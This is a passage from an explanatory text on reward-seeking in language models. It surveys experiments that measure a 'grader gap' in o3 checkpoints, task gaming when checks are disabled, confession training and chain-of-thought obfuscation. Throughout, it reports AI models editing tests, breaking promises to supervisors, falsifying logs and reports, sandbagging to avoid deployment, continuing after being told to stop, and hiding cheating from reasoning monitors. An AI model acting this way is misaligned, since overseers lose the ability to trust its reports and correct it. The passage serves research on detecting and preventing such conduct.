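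A single belief was not enough. A model that learns that graders like compact lists may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law required compact lists. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and complied. So the researchers gave each model two conflicting beliefs. One copy learned that graders prefer compact lists and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

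grader gap = rate of compact lists when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

If the first copy writes compact lists 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that followed only the users would have a negative gap. A model that ignored everybody would have a gap near zero, whatever its default style, because both copies would share that style.

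The researchers ran the same comparison for every pair among four authorities: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. They used the pairs without the grader to check whether a model had simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described.

### Checks on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model is aiming at, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained one version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favored the authority it had been trained to please in every comparison. The gap between grader and users was 81 points for the version trained to please graders.

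But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to how they trained that version rather than to the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward graders, and the user-pleasing training was the least effective of the three kinds. That is plausible, since the training still moved the model toward users. But the documents about graders might also have been more convincing than those about users, which would tilt every result toward the grader. The method therefore gives better evidence of how a model has changed than of whether it favors graders or users overall.

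A second check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on programming tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted. Both models had learned to pass by editing the test files, a form of reward hacking. For compact lists, gpt-oss-120b's average shift toward the grader rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

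The documents said nothing about editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to start building lists the way its grader favored, so the training had apparently taught something more general. The starting figure of 33 points also comes from a finished model that anybody could download.

### A promise in a programming task

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, which OpenAI had saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairings of authorities, three matters of style and two directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, whichever authority the grader was paired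 with. The pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short tasks but weaker and less consistent on some of the others.

To find out whether the same thing happened with honesty, Højmark and colleagues wrote new documents about agents that could finish a task only by secretly breaking a rule. In some, the grader rewarded finishing by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In others, the roles were reversed. The researchers then gave each model a task that it could complete only with a certain file-editing tool, and made it promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

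| | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| A model that follows the grader | breaks the promise | keeps it |
| A model that follows the leadership | keeps it | breaks the promise |
| A model that keeps promises regardless | keeps it | keeps it |
| Early o3 checkpoint | broke it 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late o3 checkpoint | broke it 87% of the time | 9% |

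The late checkpoint is close to the first row. Its 9% would look reassuring on its own, but the documents had taught it that the company's leadership wanted the task finished, so being honest and keeping its promise to a supervisor also served what leadership wanted.

Højmark and colleagues usually measure gaps in log-odds, since a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. For the late checkpoint this gives

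ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 4.2

and for the early one about 0.75. Switching the beliefs multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise by about 68, and the early checkpoint's odds by about 2.

Before it saw any of these documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a lot. We would expect this of a model that already treated finishing tasks as the way to earn reward, which it mostly was in training. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect this was because all the documents emphasized honesty, regardless of who wanted it.

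In one run, the late checkpoint wrote out the conflict. It recalled that the leadership counted a broken commitment as a failure even if the agent finished the job. Then it considered whether an honest refusal would pass the grader's tests, decided it wouldn't, made the promise, and used the tool anyway. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it isn't typical. But the overall pattern also appeared in a second task, where the model faced pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

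### Doubts about the measurement

All the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one family of models, on mostly short programming tasks. Training on thousands of invented documents might also have had unintended effects on the models, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of other requests. A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the model might not be reward-seeking or might have failed to recall the documents. The researchers also doubt that the method will keep working, because a more capable model might recognize that its new beliefs are false. They compared only a few authorities and left out OpenAI's published specification for its models, which might influence a model more than the grader does.

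Readers of the work pointed out that some of the invented facts are odd. A grader might score programs partly on style, but a company's executives are unlikely to have issued a policy on quotation marks. A model's choices might therefore favor the grader simply because the grader's documents are more believable. This could explain some of the gap at any one checkpoint, but it explains the gap's growth less well. If growing doubt about the documents on executives were the cause, the model's choices should also have shifted away from the executives when their opponents were users or European law, and those comparisons stayed fairly flat.

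Another limit is that the experiments changed the grader's criteria but never removed the grader. Baum and colleagues worry about a model that complies only when someone is scoring it, and a large grader gap doesn't show what a model would do if it thought it wasn't being scored. Højmark and colleagues predict that good behavior that depends on a grader will break down in that case, but the experiments didn't test this.

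### Errors that were never rewarded

An earlier experiment helps rule out simple habit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a model that aimed for high scores from its reward model. They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly commit, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles about them. This knowledge alone barely changed the model's behavior. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and left out the other five.

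Afterwards the model also exploited those five errors much more often. One was that reward models supposedly give higher scores to poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. A model that had learned 47 separate habits would have had no reason to write such stanzas. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the articles, the model exploited errors far less, so the spread to new errors depended on what it had learned about reward models from the articles.

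The researchers also checked whether the model had merely become suggestible. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference, such as putting text in code blocks, and then asked about a different article. The trained model was more likely to add a pointless code block when the report attributed this preference to reward models than when it named mathematicians or academic reviewers.

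The researchers set out to produce this aim, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it. But it shows that rewarding particular errors can train a model to look for whatever its reward model scores highly, if the model has already learned something about reward models. Current models are trained on a great deal of text about them.

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could search its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed after more than 70 hours of work. Asking a model about its aims is a weak test when its training rewarded it for hiding them.

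### A check that was switched off

Other researchers have looked for the same dependence in realistic work, without retraining the model. They studied task gaming, or making a task look finished when it isn't. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how the charts looked. It was to mark the work as ready if it succeeded, or undo its changes and leave the work as a draft if it failed. The model had a script for measuring both speed and appearance. The automatic check that normally enforced these requirements was not working, and the model's instructions mentioned this.

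In 2 of 77 runs, the model got under the limit by spoiling the charts' appearance, noted in its reasoning that the check wouldn't catch this, and marked the work as ready. The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from shortly before that decision. When they inserted a notice that the check was working again, the model no longer cheated. A notice that the repair was still delayed had at most a small effect, so the model wasn't just responding to being reminded of the check.

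In the original run, the model had already written that the appearance should stay the same and had twice undone changes that altered it, so it knew the requirement before it learned whether anyone would enforce it. This counts against the charitable explanation that the first notice told the model something about what the project's owners wanted. The model also never wrote in any of the 101 runs that it suspected an evaluation. The researchers claim only that beliefs about checking can cause this behavior in a realistic setting. They don't estimate how much of the model's task gaming has that cause, and the base rate of 2 in 77 is low.

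In another task, the model had to install a check that would block faulty code and then save its work without triggering it. The project already contained 258 errors. The model left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, usually by writing a check that looked only at the files it had just changed. It did this less often when the prompt said that a grader would inspect the check, and the drop was larger when the grader was a senior engineer than when it was a simple script that searched for certain text. In its reasoning, the model often guessed which text the script would look for.

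A model can respond to how it is graded without having a bad aim. In a similar task with 258 errors, a much smaller Qwen model began real repairs in 1 of 100 runs when told that only complete success counted, and in 41 of 100 when told that every repaired error earned credit. It took shortcuts 12 times in each case. A conscientious employee might respond the same way, because a marking scheme is also information about what the person who set the work cares about.

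### Excuses, habits and the urge to finish

Fear of a grader doesn't explain everything DeepSeek v4 Pro did. In one run of the chart task, other programs were slowing down the computer, and the model's measurements, which ranged from 164 to 811 milliseconds, were all above the target. It took a partial measurement of 129 milliseconds, guessed that the remaining steps would take about 20 more, and concluded that the total of 149 met the target.

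When the researchers restarted this run and announced that the automatic check was working again, the model marked the work as ready more often, in 55 of 57 attempts compared with 73 of 96 without the announcement. It reasoned that if the check failed, it could try again. If it had been trying to slip something past the grader, it should have held back, as it did when it had spoiled the charts. It seems instead to have accepted a weak argument for the conclusion that let it finish. People call this wishful thinking or self-deception, and a belief formed this way can persist even when the model is told that a strict grader will check its work.

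Some misleading reports look more like habit than planned deception. In 38 of 100 reruns of the end of one attempt, the model invented benchmark results in its description of the work. Its written reasoning contained no plan to deceive, and usually little more than a note that it was time to write the description. Earlier training may have rewarded confident reports, and the model may now produce them regardless of what happened. Alternatively, it may have planned the deception without writing the plan down.

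Models also sometimes pursue a task when no reason to do it remains. The researchers told DeepSeek v4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash that the chart project was cancelled, that nobody would keep any of the code, and that no further work was needed. Both often kept trying to reach 150 milliseconds, and Gemini sometimes continued even after being explicitly asked to end the session. Continuing served neither the people giving the instructions nor any grader the model had been told about. Training on thousands of tasks that reward completion might well produce a drive to complete tasks, a third aim besides the norm and the grader.

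The same drive could explain some cheating. In another experiment, the model had to write a program that recognizes prime numbers, but one of the tests wrongly required the program to say that 7 isn't prime, so the model could pass only by writing in that wrong answer. It did this in 12.2% of runs, but in only 0.4% when the researchers gave it a way to ask the user a question. The model apparently had no particular tendency to deceive, and cheated mostly when it had no honest way to finish.

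Other models behaved differently under similar conditions. The researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to find a hidden number using unreliable hints. It could open a file containing the answer, but the rules forbade this. The model described reading the file as cheating and reasoned that the evaluators couldn't detect it. It cheated much less when told that a grader would review all its commands. When told instead that the grader would check only a log of its guesses, it cheated about as often as before (45 of 94 runs, compared with 41 of 98). In 26 of those 45 runs, it put false entries in the log. Habit or wishful thinking can't easily explain this, because the model adjusted its deception to what the grader would see.

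Much of this interpretation rests on what models write before they answer, but a model can take its grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings by Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. Even a written sentence that sounds honest may have little effect on what the model does. In the prime-number test, DeepSeek v4 Pro often wrote that it wanted to pass just before deciding to cheat. When the researchers removed five such sentences and let the model continue, cheating fell by an average of only about 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Changing the circumstances and observing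 what the model does is slower than reading its reasoning but more reliable.

### Behavior that appears only in graded-looking tasks

Many programmers use the latest models every day and hardly ever see them cheat. Others, especially those who leave agents working alone for hours on very hard problems, say it happens regularly. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they have led some researchers to doubt that reward-seeking is a good description of what training produces.

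On their account, a model trained on a task that rewards cheating learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like this one. The rest of its training, including training in good conduct, cancels the first lesson but leaves the second largely intact. The model ends up with different characters for different settings, rather than a single character that studies its graders. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for giving one-word answers whenever a prompt contained the word "banana". The model would learn to do so, but it needn't believe that some grader likes one-word answers about bananas.

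Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The resulting model did whatever it believed would earn a high reward in the task at hand, even when that was harmful or deceptive, but it appeared well behaved where nothing suggested grading or reward. This result fits part of each account, because the model pursued reward flexibly but only in particular settings.

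Højmark and colleagues also hold that a model may seek reward in one kind of task and not in another, so the disagreement is only about tasks that look graded. In those tasks, habits alone don't easily explain their results. The o3 checkpoints learned what the fictional grader rewarded only from the documents, after reinforcement learning had ended, so habits from that training could not have reflected it. The late checkpoint must have had some general tendency to find out what its grader rewarded and do it.

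However, some misbehavior is too rigid to be explained by approval-seeking. Users complain that certain models oversell their work and keep doing so after the user objects. A model trying to please the user, or a grader with similar judgment, would stop. To separate the two explanations, one researcher has suggested taking a model that often reasons about graders and rewarding it for using very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe. If the model later said it used simple language to satisfy the grader, that would suggest that it stores even arbitrary lessons as facts about its grader.

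### What safety training changes

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares the late o3 checkpoint, which OpenAI did not release, with the early one. In its very simple setting, the user gives an instruction and a stray piece of data hints that doing the opposite earns a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It ignored the hint when the number in the data was labeled a cost or a loss, but increasingly followed it when the label was "score" or "grade". It also decoded a hint written in a programming language known for being almost unreadable.

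Telling the late checkpoint that its developers didn't want this reduced the behavior but didn't end it. Warning it that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed didn't end the behavior either, and the checkpoint sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff. The released o3, after safety training, followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint.

Discussing these results, one participant argued that safety training had probably improved o3's behavior for mostly the right reasons, because OpenAI is unlikely to have trained it on puzzles like these. The reply was that o3 still cheats in real use, and that some of its improvement comes from recognizing when its conduct is being tested. If so, the training removed part of the tendency to cheat and taught the model to hide another part. Højmark and colleagues tested only o3 checkpoints from before safety training, so their figures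 don't show how much of each occurred. They cite earlier work in which training against misconduct carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders during training.

Anthropic has reported a more hopeful trend, following incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems during security exercises. In one incident, Claude decided it was still in a simulation because it didn't recognize the genuine organizations vouching for the security of its connections, and it never reconsidered. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, but it found that this kind of biased reasoning had declined across its successive production models, and it tentatively credits changes to its training tasks. However, Anthropic had no warning of misconduct this serious from its pre-release checks. It has since added a test modeled on the problem, in which a misconfigured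 security exercise has no permitted solution.

### Hart's signs of accepting a rule

Hart's chess player follows the rules, can say what they are, criticizes other people's illegal moves and admits her own. The models in these experiments clearly know the rules. The late o3 checkpoint could recall that the company's leadership objected to broken promises, and gpt-oss-120b called its own conduct cheating. But knowing a rule is weak evidence of accepting it, since Holmes's bad man also has to know the law.

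Gpt-oss-120b showed few signs of aiming at correct work rather than the grader's approval. In the task with 258 errors, after it had taken a shortcut, the researchers asked whether the work was complete and correct. It acknowledged a problem in its reasoning 92% of the time but told the user only 33% of the time. When a monitor blocked a shortcut and told the model to fix the errors, it usually tried another shortcut. When the researchers let it choose how thoroughly a grader would review its work, it almost always chose the review that would miss the problem if it had cheated. In a run where it had done the work properly, it always chose the thorough review, but a model seeking only approval might do the same when it had nothing to hide.

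DeepSeek v4 Pro is harder to classify. In the chart task, it checked its work against a requirement that no one was enforcing and twice discarded changes that violated it, as someone who accepts a rule would. Hours of failure seem to have weakened its adherence, and it finally submitted the kind of change it had twice rejected. A person can break a rule under pressure and still accept it, but she would normally admit the breach when asked. In 39 of 100 reruns, DeepSeek gave a seriously misleading reply to a review program's question about whether it had verified the charts' appearance.

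The version of Claude that Anthropic had trained on reward hacks showed one of Hart's signs without the others. When Anthropic used it to monitor for reward hacking, it didn't cover for copies of itself. But it kept hacking in its own tasks and seemed unaware of this tendency. A developer who had tested it only as a monitor would have concluded that it accepted the rule against reward hacking.

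## Changes to training that make correctness pay

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers change many things between one model and the next, so a lower rate of cheating doesn't show which change was responsible, or whether the models now aim at the norm. Research on single changes is more informative. Developers can improve the evaluator, state the norm to the model in words, or leave a flawed reward in place and try to alter what the model learns from it.

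### Helping the evaluator see the error

The medical raters misjudge the summaries because they never open the data tables. A developer could give them a critic, a second model that reads the summaries and tables and points out the worst mistake it finds. The rater then has to check only one claim against one table, which she can do in two minutes.

Suppose 90% of raters choose the hedged summary when the critic mentions the table, and the usual 40% do when it doesn't. If the critic mentions the table in a share *c* of comparisons, the share of raters who choose correctly is

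0.4 + 0.5 × c

which passes one half once *c* exceeds 0.2. A critic that caught the contradiction only a quarter of the time would therefore be good enough to turn the average reward in favor of the right summary.

If the policy can recognize the kinds of error that the critic misses, it still gets more reward by making them, and the average does not show this. The critic also needs training, and if developers reward it for criticisms that raters find convincing, it may learn to invent convincing flaws.

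In debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, a judge decides which made the better case, and the winner gets the reward. An advocate for the confident summary risks losing if the summary misstates the results, because its opponent can quote the table. The method assumes that a lie is usually harder to defend than the truth, at least against a knowledgeable opponent. It also assumes that the judge can follow the argument that settles the dispute. If that argument depends on a statistical correction that takes an hour to explain, the judge may side with whichever advocate sounds more confident, and the reward again goes to the more persuasive answer.

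The experiments described earlier suggest that much of the benefit comes from the evidence itself. Training made the reading model much more accurate once the reward model could see the whole passage, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged legal answers better when it had a reference answer. The positivist would expect both results, reasoning that evaluators apply a rule better when they can see the facts it applies to.

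### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Developers can also replace a persuadable judge with a mechanical check, but they then need to prevent the model from tampering with it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for solving programming problems and left a loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model found the loophole in every run they observed, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and then used it 79% of the time.

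The obvious fix is to run the tests where the model's code can't reach them. This stops the code from overwriting them, but a program that handles only the tested cases still passes.

Proof checkers are much stricter. In a formal language such as Lean, a computer verifies that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps, so an elegant style or a confident tone has no effect on the result. Unless the checker has a bug, it approves only valid proofs, so its approval is about as reliable a sign as possible that the argument proves the statement.

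The remaining weakness is that the formal statement may not match what the customer wanted. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A useless program that always returns an empty list would have a valid proof, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The developer should also have required the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Somebody has to compare the statement with what the customer wanted, and the checker won't catch a mistake in that comparison. Many norms can't be formalized at all; for example, nobody knows how to write "give a fair account of both sides" in Lean.

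### Repairs to the legal reward

Sahoo and Shenk, whose legal model stopped answering questions when they rewarded it for looking lawyerly, propose several fixes to their formula. They derive the fixes from their analysis and don't report training a model with them.

The first fix adds a correctness term to the formula, *w* × (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for none). Of two otherwise identical essays, the one with a correct answer then scores higher for any positive *w*. But under the old formula, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about 2.1 points less than the model's average output late in training, so Sahoo and Shenk calculate that *w* must exceed roughly 2 for a short correct answer to score competitively.

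That figure assumes the model is sure to be right. Before training, it was right 55.6% of the time when it answered, which would earn it an average of only

(0.556 − 0.444) × w ≈ 0.11 × w

from the new term. To make up a gap of 2.1 points, *w* would have to be about 19. With a smaller weight, a model of this ability would still do best by writing a long essay, though now one with an answer in it.

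A second fix subtracts points when the output contains no answer. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that half a point would be enough. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer to apply this penalty, but a model can avoid it by guessing. Sahoo and Shenk also propose that developers stop rewarding length beyond what fits in the output limit and have the model put its answer first, where it can't be cut off. But answering before writing out any reasoning could make the model less accurate.

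The third repair is to count a citation only if it appears in a database of real cases. Checking the format isn't enough. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers to one set of test questions, and all 12 passed a format check. Five of them were "Boxx v. Long", which looks like a memorized pattern. A database check would remove the reward for invented cases, but a real case that has nothing to do with the question would still earn full reward.

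Only the first repair rewards correctness directly, and it works only because the questions had right answers that didn't depend on how lawyerly a response looked. A realist who equated the norm with the original score would have had no reason to make this repair.

### Writing the norm down

When no answer key exists, a developer can at least give the model a written standard, such as a constitution or specification, and have an AI judge score outputs against it. In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, the model also learns the text of the standard and practices reasoning about how it applies before answering.

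One principle for the medical summaries might be "Never state a conclusion more firmly than the trial's tables support". A model that reasoned from this principle would have a reason to check the tables, even for a kind of trial no rater had seen. But developers still score the results, and a judge without the tables would approve a summary that only sounded careful.

Models that break written requirements often understand them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on tasks where a test conflicted with the written specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning. In 34%, the agent described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. The sample contains only episodes with cheating, so it can't show how often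 a specification prevented cheating.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers an explanation. A model can treat a safety rule as evidence of what its developers want, or as an obstacle between it and the reward. If the email agent treats the rule against disclosing private messages as evidence, it will also avoid hinting at their contents, but if it treats the rule as an obstacle, it will look for a hint that the monitor won't recognize. When an undetected violation earns more reward than compliance, even after penalties, training favors treating the rule as an obstacle. Further training can then make the model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

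Baum doubts that separate alignment training will fix this. A model that can distinguish alignment exercises from ordinary tasks may learn to respect the rules only in the exercises, much as a model can explain a safety rule when asked and then ignore it while preparing a cyberattack. This analysis of incentives shows what training can favor, not how often training produces it. It does imply that the right way to test a constitution or specification is to check whether the model follows it during ordinary work that doesn't look like a safety exercise, and that good answers to questions about the text are much weaker evidence.

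### Legal rules and legal methods

Company-written principles also raise the question of who chose them. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should draw on law, because in a democracy legal rules come from public institutions that people can hold to account. Under their approach, an AI agent marketing a product would avoid fraudulent claims just as a human seller must, whether or not fraud law applies to AI agents.

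They also want models to use legal methods of interpretation when a rule doesn't settle a case. Courts read statutes using canons that specify which sources a judge may consult and how to reason about them. A model could apply similar canons to a vague principle in its constitution. Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an agent with uncertain instructions must sometimes ask the principal what she meant.

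Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, gives the example of a user who tells an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for May 30, 2027. The top-rated hotel with a vacancy costs $1,000 because the town is hosting the Indianapolis 500 that day, and equally good hotels nearby are much cheaper. The assistant has to work out whether the user is going to the race. Law offers guidance on interpreting such an instruction from its wording, past dealings and common commercial practice. It also requires the assistant to put the user's interests ahead of any commission for its developer. Boeglin calls this using law as a coach for AI, whereas earlier writers treated it mainly as an umpire.

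The comparison is useful for training because an umpire gives only verdicts, while statutes and court opinions also contain rules and reasons. GPT-4o probably learned its firm grasp of precedent from those rules and reasons.

Kolt and colleagues present law as a lower bound on good conduct, not a complete solution. Developers would still have to decide which country's laws apply and whether the model should interpret them by their wording or their purpose. An AI judge that scored legal compliance could also reward outputs that only look lawful. A model can also know the law thoroughly without accepting it, as Holmes's bad man does.

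### Paying for confessions

OpenAI has tested rewarding models for reporting their own shortcuts, as an alternative to trying to detect every one. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

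Confession training aims to remove the usual reason for lying, and *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might work even if the reward model is easy to fool. In the paper's example, a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more. When the model then has to report whether it cheated, a false denial might also succeed half the time. But if the model confesses, it can easily show how the trick worked, and the reward model has only one specific claim to check. If the reward model accepts the honest confession more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more than denying.

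OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text whose sentences contained set numbers of words, such as a letter from a chef with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to print "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. Confessing truthfully was the easiest way to get the judge's approval. This is one of the best results for the optimists.

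Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Taken literally, this figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the confession rate depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would have confessed to about 91% of its failures if it had misbehaved half the time, but to only 56% if it had misbehaved a tenth of the time.

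It is also unclear how much of the improvement is in honesty. The original GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well, and when its developers examined its missed confessions, they found none that looked like deliberate omissions. Training may mainly have made the model more thorough. On a test of sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, confessions seemed to get worse after training. Barak and colleagues found that the model usually admitted giving wrong answers but omitted the fact most important for deciding whether to trust it, which is that it gave them to avoid scoring above 50%, a score that would have prevented its deployment.

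Other researchers at Anthropic trained a model to report honestly on its own behavior, then tested it in five new settings, three of which used models that had learned to lie about a particular fact. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%. They also tried reserving a section of the output for honesty, but this worked no better than general honesty training. In related work, training on questions the model already answered honestly had almost no effect. If that holds generally, developers need training cases in which the model would otherwise lie, and they must be able to tell what is true in those cases.

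*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest reporter more completely by putting it in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers switch off while the main model works. Training the reporter then can't worsen or improve the main model's behavior, so this method, like confessions, reveals misconduct without preventing it.

A model can still write its confession to win the judge's approval. Suppose it has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better by confessing to a few trivial faults instead. As in Christiano's problem, the model gives the answer that a person would believe from the evidence available to her. OpenAI's researchers say they are exploring judges with more computing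 time than the model, and heavy penalties for leaving out any tampering.

Models can also learn to confess too readily. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. An admission may also be worded so blandly that it hides the violation. Some of the cheating agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* told users about a "compatibility value" without mentioning that the value broke the specification.

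Confessions address part of Baum's objection. The judge doesn't need a record of what the model actually did, so developers can ask for confessions throughout ordinary training, not only in safety exercises. The model then has fewer cues for limiting its honesty to those exercises, though it may still find cues that distinguish training from use.

### When training acts on the reasoning

In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes what happened in a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The run was not part of any production model.

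During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

We can combine these percentages by imagining a batch of tasks that initially contained 100 shortcuts and assuming that the 26% rise was in the number of shortcuts.

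| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. A developer who monitored only the language of the reasoning would have thought that cheating was declining.

For example, suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and mentioning a shortcut loses 1 point. On a hard problem, an honest attempt that passes 10% of the time earns an average of 0.1. A shortcut that always passes earns 0 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. The penalty makes an admitted shortcut score lower than an honest attempt, as a developer would want, but an unmentioned shortcut still scores highest. Confession training reverses the incentive to stay silent by rewarding the model for admitting the shortcut.

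A comparison run strengthens the case that pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about cheating. In that run, done after Google had stopped making the reasoning visible, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is only one small run and one comparison, but OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) showed that a weaker model could catch o3-mini cheating by reading its reasoning, often far better than by watching its actions alone. But when training put enough pressure on the reasoning itself, models learned to hide their intent. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the method they use to check for misconduct.

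The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several such incidents at Anthropic. CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning. The paper warns that developers may mistake deliberate misconduct for an innocent error because the reasoning looks innocent. If they use that reasoning to start training a later model, that model may also learn to conceal misconduct.

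Google's result is the clearest support here for the sceptics. Baum and colleagues hold that a reward can teach only that a violation is penalised if noticed, and this model became much better at leaving its violations unmentioned. The result gives less support to their wider claim about what developers can find out, because Google could still count the silent shortcuts from signs left in the solutions.

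### Permission to take the shortcut

Models that learn to cheat on some tasks can also start cheating on others or become misaligned in other ways. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that did little harm, its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure. After a model learned to cheat in Anthropic's own programming environments, it scored worse on all six of the company's measures of misalignment, which covered more than programming. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models, which learned to cheat consistently but only sometimes became misaligned in other ways.

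One explanation is that a model which breaks the rules and earns a reward learns that rule-breaking is acceptable. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this. During training, the developer adds an instruction to take the shortcut, then removes it when the model goes into use. The shortcut still earns a reward, but taking it now counts as doing what the developer asked. In Anthropic's experiment, inoculation prompting prevented the broader misalignment, as did stopping the cheating and using more varied safety training.

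Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed a visible test by storing its expected result. In some training prompts, they asked for code that worked only on the provided test case and failed on all other inputs. They tried four versions of this instruction. With two of them, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, even though every example cheated. It had apparently learned useful things from the examples, such as how to write code in the right format, without learning to cheat.

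Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a model gives a cheating program a probability of 1% when the prompt is neutral. The loss is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, so training has to change the model a great deal. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 80%, the loss is only about 0.2, and training has much less to change. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behavior before training usually prevented it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases.

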